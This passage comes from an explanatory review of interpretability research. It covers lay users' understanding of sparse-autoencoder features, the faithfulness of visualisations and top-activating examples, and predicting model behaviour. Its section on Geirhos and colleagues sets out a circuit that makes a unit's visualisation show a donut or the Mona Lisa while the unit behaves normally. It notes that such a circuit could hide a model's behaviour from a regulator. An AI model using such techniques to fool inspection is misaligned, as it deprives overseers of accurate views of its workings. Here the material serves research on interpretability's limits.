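s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

A click on a pixel of average brightness scores 0.5, and a click on the brightest pixel scores 1. A click at the same brightness rank scores lower when the feature's response is concentrated in a small area. For example, a click on a pixel brighter than 90% of the others scores 0.75 if 80% of the pixels are below average, but 0.9 if only 50% are.

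Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average 0.35 in the concentrated case above. People also tend to click on the main object rather than at random, which could produce a good score without any understanding of the feature. The instructions did warn participants that the feature need not concern the main object. The 2021 occlusion test measured this kind of guesswork by including a group that saw no reference images, and a similar group would make the pointing scores easier to interpret.

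There is no single correct description of a feature, so the researchers scored descriptions in two ways. Plausibility measures how well a description fits the nine photographs. A separate network that compares images with text calculates this score using the description and a small crop around the strongest response in each photograph. An unrelated description would score about 0.19, and the observed scores ran from 0.13 to 0.35. Agreement measures how similar different participants' descriptions are.

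The table gives the results of Colin and colleagues, with pointing scores multiplied by 100. The second pointing column shows scores for the same clicks measured against heatmaps from a different method.

| Network | Learned from | Pointing | Pointing, other heatmaps | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
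| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People learned something from these displays. They usually clicked where the feature responded more than average, and their descriptions fitted the photographs better than unrelated descriptions would have. These results support the access view better than the two-photograph test did, because nobody could succeed by rejecting a wrong answer. The displays also gave people a lot to go on, with three kinds of picture for each feature.

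The four networks at the bottom of the table are foundation models, which learn from very large collections of images without category labels and then serve many purposes. They score lower on all three measures than ViT-B, a network of the same size trained on labelled images. The size of the gap in pointing depends on the heatmap method. With the other method, CLIP and DINOv3 come within two points of ViT-B and score higher than the smaller ViT-S. The low pointing scores of SigLIP and DINOv2 depend less on the method, since these two come last with either one.

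Plausibility has a similar weakness, since the network used to judge the descriptions is a version of CLIP. Of the four foundation models, CLIP has the highest plausibility but only the third-highest agreement, as one would expect if the judge were slightly biased towards features like its own. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that an outside judge introduces its own biases, but they found broadly similar results with six other judges.

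They also checked whether the results depended on the particular SAE, since SAEs can differ a lot between training runs. They trained a second SAE for each network and looked for matching features. Between 50% and 84% of the original features had a match, and restricting the analysis to these changed no network's pointing score by more than about three points. DINOv2 had the highest proportion of matches of the six networks, even though people had trouble locating its features.

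### What makes a feature clear

The best predictor of clarity was locality, meaning how far a feature's response is concentrated in a small part of the image. Colin and colleagues measured it on the heatmaps with a formula that gives 1 if a single pixel contains the whole response and 0 if the response is the same everywhere. For a picture of n pixels with brightnesses x, it is

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

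where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the brightnesses and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a picture of four pixels, a response of (1, 0, 0, 0) has an H of 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) has 0.59, and (1, 1, 1, 1) has 0. Across the six networks, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with pointing, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. A concentrated response gives viewers a definite thing to look at, whereas a response spread over half a photograph leaves them to guess what the highlighted regions have in common.

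In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for the same pattern across individual units and found no reliable link between a concentrated response and accuracy. The displays may account for the difference. Zimmermann's participants saw whole photographs without heatmaps, so they could not tell whether a response was concentrated. Colin and colleagues gave people heatmaps, which help most when they single out one spot. If this is the reason, locality makes features clearer only when the display shows where the response is.

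Networks also had clearer features when they broadly agreed with people about which things are alike, for example that a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. The correlations were about 0.85 on one set of human judgements, but weaker and not statistically significant on a second. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as which two butterflies look more alike, made no difference, and neither did relying on the same regions of an image as people do. Training on human labels directly rewards organising images by human categories, which may partly explain why networks trained that way did better here.

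Colin and colleagues compared the scores with three measures of network performance, including classification accuracy, and found no significant correlation. They conclude that clarity and performance are largely independent, but that is a stronger claim than data from only six networks can support. The correlation between plausibility and performance at segmentation (dividing a photograph into its objects) was −0.77, which just misses statistical significance and would be a substantial trade-off if real. The results do show that better performance does not bring clearer features, as the 2023 study also found with a different test. DINOv3, whose training encourages localised features, is both one of the most capable networks in the set and one of the clearer foundation models, so a trade-off is not inevitable.

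### Confident and wrong

Participants could not tell which networks they understood. Average confidence ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68 on the five-point scale across networks, although participants were considerably better at pointing to and describing the features of some networks than others. Confidence correlated only weakly with the quality of the descriptions (0.34 for plausibility and 0.30 for agreement).

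DINOv2's features drew the highest confidence of all six networks, yet they came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. People felt fairly sure they knew what a feature was, but they described the same feature differently. Colin and colleagues say researchers have made a similar mistake by treating DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable features.

The exact rankings deserve less weight than the general pattern. DINOv2 is only 0.4 points behind SigLIP on pointing, and with the other heatmaps SigLIP is last by a wide margin. DINOv2's lead in confidence is also small, at 0.07 over ViT-B, whose features people located and described well. Participants rated their confidence in their descriptions, not their clicks, so the comparison with pointing is indirect. Confidence is still a poor guide, because people felt about as sure of the features they misread as of those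 they read correctly. Colin and colleagues show individual features that participants named confidently but badly, and others that they named hesitantly but well.

It is unclear why DINOv2 in particular inspires confidence, but it may be because the photographs that strongly activate its features often share an obvious subject. If all nine showed kitchens, a viewer would confidently write "kitchens", even if the feature responded to something harder to name that extended across the room.

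Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in the 2020 experiments, where people were both more accurate and more confident with photographs than with synthetic images. Those participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, so they could adjust their confidence. People who describe a feature in words, look through a feature browser or read a research post get no such feedback. The lack of feedback may explain part of the difference, although the studies differ in too many other ways to be certain.

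The result supports the persuasion view on one point, that a sense of understanding is poor evidence of understanding. It also affects how to interpret studies that only ask people whether a feature looks clear. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 non-experts rated displays of SAE features and raw units as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which were which. They rated SAE features as clearer at every layer of the network. This is good evidence that SAE features seem clearer to non-experts, but showing that non-experts also read them more accurately would require testing their readings on new images.

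### Can an automatic score replace people?

Testing people is expensive, and SAEs produce thousands of features for a single layer. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that judging all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic measures. In 2024, Zimmermann and other colleagues introduced one such measure, which compares the images in the standard test by how similar they would look to a person. Colin and colleagues report that it correlates with the human results. But it approximates people's performance on the two-photograph test, so it may well reproduce the inflated baseline too.

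The alternative is to ask a language model to interpret the feature, as in the automatic score that Chiaburu and colleagues adapted to images. Earlier research found that such scores agree with human judgements for language model features. Chiaburu and colleagues tested their image version in their own user study and consider it validated.

Even a validated score of this type measures something different from a lay person's understanding. The language model receives only captions, and the quality of its explanation depends heavily on how finely the researchers divide the image into patches. A person looks at whole photographs and perhaps a heatmap. A feature that is easy to see but hard to put into words could therefore score badly even though people recognise it, and a feature that appears as a subtle regularity across many captions could score well even though people miss it.

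The choice of test images is another concern, because the score depends on telling a feature's strongest images from random ones. People could do this in the standard test but did much worse with photographs whose activations were slightly less extreme. A language model's explanation might fail in the same way without lowering its score. Testing explanations on moderately activating images, and on lookalikes that should not activate the feature, would reveal such failures.

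The usual indicators of SAE quality do not track the automatic score, so a designer cannot choose features for a public display by picking those from the SAE that reconstructs activations best or has the tidiest dictionary. An automatic score could still help to narrow thousands of features down to a few hundred candidates. A high score means that a language model can predict the feature's strongest responses from a particular description. Only a test with people can establish whether lay viewers would arrive at that description themselves, or notice when they had arrived at a wrong one.

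## Does the display show what the network computes?

A person can read a display correctly and still be wrong about the network if the display isn't faithful, that is, if it doesn't reflect what the network computes. Researchers can test faithfulness without viewers, but their results show the limits of what even a careful lay user could learn from the display.

### A feather unit that looks like a donut

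Geirhos and colleagues, who made network visualisations display the Mona Lisa, explain their method with a simpler example. The last layer of GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1) has one unit, F, that responds to feathers and another, D, that responds to donuts. They aim to add a unit, A, that responds to feathers in photographs but whose synthetic visualisation shows a donut.

The swap exploits the fact that a synthetic visualisation starts as random noise and ends as an image unlike any photograph. At every step, it is easy to tell a photograph from a visualisation in progress. Geirhos and colleagues trained a classifier, unit E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, and it was right 99.49% of the time on images it had not seen before. Two more units then use E as a switch:

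B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Here k is any large number, say 100. Suppose a photograph of a feather gives F = 8 and D = 0. E is 1, so B is 0, C is 8 and A is 8, the same as the original feather unit. When someone visualises A, E is 0, so B equals D, and C stays at 0 because F never reaches 100. The only way to raise A is then to make the image more like a donut, so the optimisation produces an image of a donut.

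To display the Mona Lisa, Geirhos and colleagues replaced D with a unit whose weights contained the painting's pattern. They also copied the circuit for every unit in the last layer, which let them shuffle all of the layer's pictures. GoogLeNet's top prediction was correct for 69.1% of test photographs before this change and 68.7% after it. The small drop in accuracy came from the classifier's occasional mistakes.

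A second method needs no classifier because synthetic images activate units far more strongly than photographs do, as Borowski and colleagues also found. Geirhos and colleagues added a term to each of the 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50. The term stays at zero for natural images and dominates the unit's output only at higher activations. The visualisations of all 512 units became nearly identical, while the network's accuracy did not change.

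A company could in theory use such a circuit to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator. Geirhos and colleagues don't know whether this will ever be realistic, and they present the circuits mainly as proof that a unit's picture may not match its behaviour. People using a public feature browser have little reason to fear sabotage, so it matters more to them whether the same mismatch occurs in unaltered networks.

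### Synthetic images in ordinary networks

Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unaltered GoogLeNet. They made a synthetic image for each unit in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known category. If the image for "cat" shows what the network responds to in photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same category and 0 means as similar as two photographs of different categories.

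The synthetic images scored close to 0 through about the first two-thirds of the network, meaning that the activations for a cat photograph were no more similar to those for the synthetic cat than to those for a photograph of a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthetic visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images.

This conclusion is broad, given that the check covered only one network, one visualisation method and the units of one layer. A picture can also be informative even if the network processes it oddly. A line drawing of a cat would probably produce unusual activations in the early layers too, but it would still correctly suggest that a unit responds to cats. The result is more of a problem for viewers who look closely at the picture and assume that its textures and shapes are those the network relies on in photographs.

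### What the theorem rules out

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better method could solve the problem. Suppose a viewer knows which inputs activate a unit most and least, knows both activations, and wants to predict the unit's activation for another input. If activations run from 0 to 1, guessing the midpoint, 0.5, is never wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two extreme inputs can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether the new activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

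Images of two pixels are enough to show the difficulty. Let a and b be the brightness of the pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. One unit computes 0.9a + 0.1b and another computes 0.1a + 0.9b. Both have their minimum, 0, when both pixels are black and their maximum, 1, when both are white, so their visualisations are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, the first unit has an activation of 0.9 and the second has 0.1. Knowing that both units are weighted sums does not help a viewer predict these activations from the visualisations. It would help if the image had a single pixel, because two points determine a straight line. This is one of the few cases in which the theorem allows reliable prediction.

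The theorem rules out any way of interpreting the pictures that works for every network, but the networks on which a given method fails may be rare among those that people actually train. The theorem is therefore compatible with the results of the standard two-photograph test, in which people shown synthetic images did better than chance. It also assumes that the viewer has seen only images that produce extreme activations. Photographs that activate the unit moderately would provide more information, as would knowledge of the network's structure.

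Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic visualisations to come up with ideas about a unit, not to confirm them, and always showing them with dataset images. They add that this combination is not completely safe either, because others have shown that a unit's top-activating examples can also be manipulated.

### Dog faces and car grilles

Top-activating examples are real inputs, but they show only the top of a unit's range. Consider a hypothetical unit and a collection of 50,000 photographs, 300 of which show a dog's face. The unit's activation is between 8 and 10 for 200 of these and between 4 and 6 for the other 100. Another 900 photographs show the front of a car, and the grille in each also produces an activation between 4 and 6. For all the other photographs, the activation is below 1.

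Three-quarters of the 1,200 photographs that appreciably activate this unit show cars, but the nine strongest images are all dog faces, so a viewer would reasonably call it a dog-face unit. If the viewer later sees an activation of 5 for a photograph similar to those 1,200, the odds are nine to one that the unit is responding to a car grille.

Every image in the display is accurate, but the selection is misleading. If the designer drew nine photographs at random from all 1,200, the chance of seeing no cars would be less than one in 250,000. The selection also depends on the collection. If the photographs came from a traffic camera, the same unit's nine strongest images might all show cars, and a viewer would give the unit a different name with just as much confidence.

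### One neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a real case of this dependence in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an early language model from 2018. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of 768 neurons in the final layer, a list of numbers that researchers often use to represent the whole sentence.

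The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". The top sentences from the question-answering passages described events and began with a date. Those from the novels described someone taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Anyone who saw the top sentences from only one of these sources would think the neuron represented the pattern they shared.

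Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a neuron's strongest examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of strongest examples, compared with 14% of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections.

The researchers repeated the test with randomly chosen directions in the layer. The annotators found patterns in 82% of these sets, about as often as for neurons. A convincing set of top-activating examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron or direction has any special role in the model.

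The geometry of the activations partly explains this. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each of the four collections occupies its own region. The strongest examples for any direction come from the far edge of a region, where the sentences are likely to be close neighbours and so have something in common, even if the direction has no meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues also blame annotator error, since people sometimes find patterns in random sentences.

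Some patterns were more than an illusion. Certain words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose, which suggests that the neuron and the word are connected across the neuron's whole range of activation. In the novels, 27% of the neuron-word pairs checked showed this trend, but only 7.4% showed it in both the novels and the question-answering passages. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore advise testing any interpretation on several datasets.

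Viégas and Wattenberg, two of the researchers on this study, later proposed dashboards for chatbots. The study's advice applies to the gauges on those dashboards too, because designers also use a particular set of texts to find the direction that each gauge measures. A gauge that is accurate on those texts might measure something else in a different kind of conversation.

### Where a feature responds and what makes it respond

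An activation heatmap often helps with ambiguous examples by showing which part of the input matters, but in a vision transformer the brightest patch isn't always the one that caused the response. A vision transformer divides a photograph into small patches and keeps a separate activation vector for each. At every layer, a step called attention can mix information from all the other patches into each vector. In later layers, the vector for an empty piece of floor may therefore carry information about a person elsewhere in the picture.

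Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe an SAE feature of this kind in CLIP, one of the networks that Colin and colleagues tested. They call it "Despair". In one photograph, the feature responds most strongly on a patch of background floor, so a viewer who relied on the heatmap would look there. But spilled pills elsewhere in the picture drive the response, and the feature responds only when the pills appear together with a frowning face.

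Han and colleagues found the pills by working backwards from the feature's activation to the patches that influenced it. The same kind of calculation produces a saliency map, which explains the network's output instead of an internal activation. Different saliency methods can give conflicting results, so the researchers needed a way to check theirs.

They used an insertion test, which starts with a blank image and puts patches back one at a time, starting with those a method ranks most important. The better the ranking, the sooner the feature's activation recovers. In an invented example, a photograph has four patches, showing a floor, a wall, pills and a face. The heatmap ranks the floor and wall first, so the activations after each step might be 0, 0, 1 and 10, an average of 2.75. A ranking that starts with the pills and then the face might give 1, 10, 10 and 10, an average of 7.75.

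Across the layers of CLIP, the patches that Han and colleagues found by working backwards restored the activation much better than the brightest patches on the heatmap. They did slightly better even for features whose heatmaps already highlighted a sensible area. However, a few patches on a blank background make a very unusual image, so the test can't fully show how the feature behaves in complete photographs.

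Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand to see how often the two kinds of map disagreed. Disagreements were rare in the early layers and most common at layer 22, where they affected about 14% of the features. Even there, the heatmaps marked roughly the right area for most features. The features on which the maps disagreed were often abstract, such as "knight in armour" or "three". The researchers acknowledge that judging features by eye is subjective.

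The mismatch also complicates tests of lay users. If people were asked to click where "Despair" would respond, someone who clicked on the pills would score badly against the activation heatmap, even though they had found part of the cause.

### What a feature detects and what it does

In language models, the text that activates a feature can be a poor guide to the feature's effect on the model's output. One way to measure this effect is steering, which changes the model's activations during text generation to push its output towards a concept.

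Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores. Both scores use a list of the 20 tokens closest to the feature's direction, which they found with the logit lens. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral opening "In my experience," strongly amplified the feature, and measured how likely the model became to continue with a token from the list.

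One feature's list consists of versions of the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82, so it mostly responds to words on its list, but its output score is only 0.000005. Moderately increasing its activation does not make the model write about anything primary. When the researchers increased it much further, the model began repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

A second feature, whose list consists of versions of "hair", has the opposite profile, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Increasing the feature by a suitable amount makes the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess. The words that activate the feature most give little reason to expect this.

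Arad and colleagues examined 2,600 features in one version of Google's Gemma 2 model and 4,200 in a larger one. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Those in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. Features in between usually scored low on both.

A feature with a low output score may still influence the output, because the researchers used one short prompt and looked only for an increase in the feature's own words. The feature could act by changing features in later layers, as many of the middle-layer features may do. Still, the scores show that a label based on activating text does not reliably describe what the feature does. A viewer who sees a feature called "primary" light up learns much more about the text the model has processed than about the text it will produce.

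The distinction can also make SAEs more useful. SAE features had performed poorly at steering on an earlier benchmark, AxBench. Arad and colleagues thought this was partly because the benchmark had no principled way of choosing features. When they kept only features with high output scores, steering scores at two layers of the larger model rose from 0.191 and 0.140 in the original benchmark to 0.546 and 0.470, on a scale from 0 to 2.

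Choosing better features accounts for only part of this improvement. Arad and colleagues already obtained 0.293 and 0.387 when they repeated the benchmark without filtering. Filtering raised those scores by about 86% at one layer and 21% at the other. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better still, scoring about 1.07 at both layers.

### Are clearer features more useful?

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more understandable features are also more useful for controlling a model. They compared whole SAEs, training 90 of them on three language models with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured how understandable the features were with an automatic score based on a language model's explanations of them, like the score that Chiaburu and colleagues adapted to images. To measure usefulness,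 they steered each model with a sample of features and had a language model rate whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

They then compared every possible pair of SAEs. The rank correlation was 0.298, meaning the SAE with the clearer features was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. Clarity is therefore a weak guide to usefulness. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for the SAEs with the fewest active features. It was slightly negative for those with several hundred, although these groups contained only 15 SAEs each and the negative results could easily be due to chance.

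Wang and colleagues also selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence about the next word. This raised steering scores more than Arad and colleagues' method did in all three models, for example from 0.233 to 0.328 in the smaller Gemma model. Wang and colleagues report that the link between clarity and usefulness disappeared after this selection.

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. Wang and colleagues compared clarity with the percentage improvement in steering after selection, not with the final steering score. An SAE that steered well from the start would have less room for a large percentage improvement. The correlation of −0.07 therefore shows that clarity doesn't predict how much an SAE gains from better selection, but the clearest features could still be useful for steering.

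### Clear features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether clear features show that a network has learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. The random copies cannot write a sentence, so if clear features reflect what a model has learned, the copies' features should be much harder to explain.

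Heap and colleagues measured this with a similar automatic test. The trained and random versions of the largest Pythia model scored very similarly. The test could still detect a lack of structure. When the researchers fed the model new random numbers each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation, scores fell almost to chance.

Much of the structure probably comes from language itself. Any particular word is rare, and a random network still gives each word a fairly consistent pattern of activations. An SAE can therefore find an easily explained feature that responds to a single word, such as "Tuesday". A display of this feature would be faithful only in the sense that the network's activations depend on the word. A viewer would learn something about the text from it, but nothing about what the model had learned.

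Heap and colleagues counted how many different tokens activated each feature in trained and random models. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, while features in the random models continued to respond to only one or a few. The automatic scores also distinguished trained from random models better when the models were small, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found a clear gap. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score cannot show that SAEs have succeeded, but they do not claim that SAEs fail on trained models.

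*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reversed the experiment by keeping the trained language model and restricting the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for the clarity of their features, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They also did about as well as ordinary SAEs (0.73 against 0.72) in a test of editing single facts, such as changing the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while keeping its answer for the city's language as French.

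However, the restriction still left considerable room for learning. Each direction needed a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, where 1 means identical. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to the starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The SAE could also learn when each feature should activate. Stricter versions did worse. With completely fixed directions, the SAE scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on the editing test. When the encoder, which determines what activates each feature, was random instead, only about 30% of features had a clarity score above 0.7.

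Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check which ones an SAE found. In the more realistic of two versions, some features were common and others very rare. Three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in real text, so these percentages may not carry over to real models. But they show that an SAE can reproduce activations fairly well while missing most of the features behind them. A model may therefore have a rare concept even if a user searches a feature browser for it and finds nothing.

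The researchers present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves, and they offer the restricted versions as a standard for new designs to beat. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, take a similarly moderate position, although in one case only 30% of the features they found reappeared when they changed the SAE's random starting point. They regard a set of SAE features as a practical way to divide up a model's activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

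### Better pictures and more readable networks

Defenders of SAEs can accept much of this criticism if they treat each feature as a hypothesis. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that an explanation of a vision model should make sense to people, allow controlled experiments and support precise changes to the model's behaviour. On this account, a display is the start of an investigation. The argument suits researchers, who can run the experiments, but a lay user who sees a labelled feature in a browser usually has only the label and the examples.

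*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tries to improve the pictures by making synthetic images whose activations inside the network statistically match those of real images, and which follow the paths most relevant to the chosen unit. This addresses the complaint that synthetic images and photographs activate different units on the way through a network. Görgün and colleagues report clearer images than earlier methods across several kinds of network. But a single image for the invented unit above could show a dog's face or a grille without showing how often the unit responds to each.

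Causal maps like those of Han and colleagues correct a different error but require more computation. An activation heatmap requires one pass through the network, whereas a causal map also requires a calculation back to the input for each feature. A public tool could reasonably show both and mark the features for which they differ.

Geirhos and colleagues see more promise in changing the networks. Under their theorem, a viewer needs to know something about a network's structure, so researchers could build networks with a structure that makes the pictures reliable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes up the broader idea of building networks that are easier to interpret. It studies language models in which most of the weights are zero. In two such models, roughly 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights had a describable role that held up on new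 text, compared with about 1% in a similar ordinary model. This is a large improvement, but most of the nonzero weights remain unexplained, and the result concerns the connections between units, not displays of their activations.

These networks are also small. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents models designed to let researchers test interpretability methods against known answers. The models have five layers and were trained on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. Their neurons specialise in things such as surface grammar, the states of characters and basic storytelling conventions. Models of this size cannot represent abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

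## Can lay users predict how the model handles new inputs?

Someone can read a faithful display correctly and still be wrong about what the network will do with an unfamiliar input. In an invented example, two image classifiers detect the same two features, "snow" and "snout". A feature's activation is 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. Each classifier multiplies the activations by its own weights, adds the results, and outputs "wolf" if the total is above 1.5. The first classifier has a weight of 2 for snow and 0.5 for snout. The second has 0.5 for snow and 2 for snout.

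| Photograph | Active features | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | snow and snout | 2.5 (wolf) | 2.5 (wolf) |
| Wolf on grass | snout | 0.5 (not wolf) | 2 (wolf) |
| Snow without an animal | snow | 2 (wolf) | 0.5 (not wolf) |

The classifiers look identical to a viewer who has only seen wolves in snow, since both features are active and both totals are 2.5. But only the second classifier will recognise a wolf on grass. The viewer cannot predict this difference because the display shows which features are active but not how the classifier uses them.

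A better display could show each feature's contribution, which is its activation multiplied by its weight. For the wolf in snow, the contributions would be 2 and 0.5 in one classifier and 0.5 and 2 in the other, so the viewer could tell the classifiers apart. This is harder in a deep network, where a feature's effect depends on what later layers do with it. The viewer could instead check the classifier's answer for one photograph of a wolf on grass.

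### Do the clearest units matter most?

Concentrating on the units that are easiest to understand, such as those that respond to a single category, would be a sensible way to predict a network's behaviour if such units had the most influence on it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three image networks. They measured each unit's class selectivity, which compares its average activation for its favourite category with its average for all the others:

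selectivity = (favourite − others) / (favourite + others)

A unit that averages 6 for wolves and 2 for other categories has a selectivity of 4/8, or 0.5. A unit that responds equally to everything has a selectivity of 0, and one that responds only to wolves has a selectivity of 1.

They then set units to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network that read handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage (0.095). In a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. This correlation came mostly from the early layers, and in the later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated.

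The same experiments also linked a network's internals to its performance on new images. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. When they removed units in random order, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. They argue that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so each removal is more likely to disrupt something the network relies on. Across 192 networks trained on correct labels with different settings, the correlation between robustness to removal and accuracy on new images was 0.914.

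A viewer could not have seen this in a display, because measuring it required repeated interventions. The result also concerns a mild form of generalisation, since the new images came from the same source as the training images. Morcos and colleagues say that testing on a different source would be more demanding.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, 2018) replied that average accuracy does not show what selective units do. They studied a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally large categories lowers the average by 0.06 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50%.

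In these examples, the categories most affected by the damage matched the pictures that activated the unit. A viewer who recognised the bed unit could therefore have guessed which categories depended on it. This supports the access view more than the results of Morcos and colleagues do, but the prediction is about a damaged network, not about how an intact network handles a new kind of input.

Removing a unit from a finished network can also mislead, because if several units do the same job, removing any one of them will seem harmless. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) avoided this problem by penalising or rewarding selectivity during training. In one network, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network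 they tried. In follow-up work, they found that networks with less selective units also performed better on naturally corrupted images. A network full of units that each respond to a single category is therefore not a safer choice for unfamiliar inputs, even though its display would be easier to read.

### Forecasting from the inside

A more recent paper, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), shows that a network's internals on familiar inputs can reveal how it will treat unfamiliar ones. The researchers trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks. Several rules gave perfect answers on the familiar data but different answers on new data, as in the wolf example. The researchers looked at attention patterns, which show how strongly each position in the input draws on the others. Using only the patterns on familiar data, they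 successfully predicted which rule each network would follow on new data.

They also found that a pattern could predict a rule without supporting it. When they disabled some patterns, they found that these had been suppressing the rule they predicted. Similarly, fire engines outside a building are evidence of a fire, even though they are there to put it out. The finding is awkward for a strict version of the intervention view, because a reading can be useful for prediction even when an intervention shows that the obvious causal explanation is wrong.

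Lay viewers are in a weaker position than these researchers, who had hundreds of networks and could check every prediction. Someone looking at one chatbot or classifier has no record of what a pattern meant in similar models. The tasks in the study were also simple and artificial, and Li and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) takes a causal approach to the same problem and tests it on five language tasks. Researchers first identify the mechanism that produces a model's correct answers on familiar inputs. They then predict that the model will answer an unfamiliar input correctly if it uses the same mechanism there. This requires inspecting the model's internals as it runs on the new input, so the method is closer to a check on an answer than to a forecast made in advance.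 *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* still describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for the field.

### What people predict without a display

People form expectations about a model even if they never see inside it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict how well it will answer another, which they call the human generalisation function. Each respondent estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples from 79 tasks, including law, literature and reasoning problems. Respondents came from the survey site Prolific and had to pass two comprehension checks.

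For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. Vafa and colleagues therefore used early responses to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, a trained version of BERT could tell which was which about 81% of the time. A simpler method that used only whether the model's answer was correct did so 60% of the time. The trained BERT also predicted that people would revise their expectations more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

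To find out whether such expectations are accurate, Vafa and colleagues scored them with the formula

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where b is the probability a person gives to a correct answer, and y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not. The number α sets how important it is to foresee a wrong answer. With α = 1, it suits someone who relies on the model whenever they think it is at least 50% likely to be right. With α = 99, it suits someone who requires 99%.

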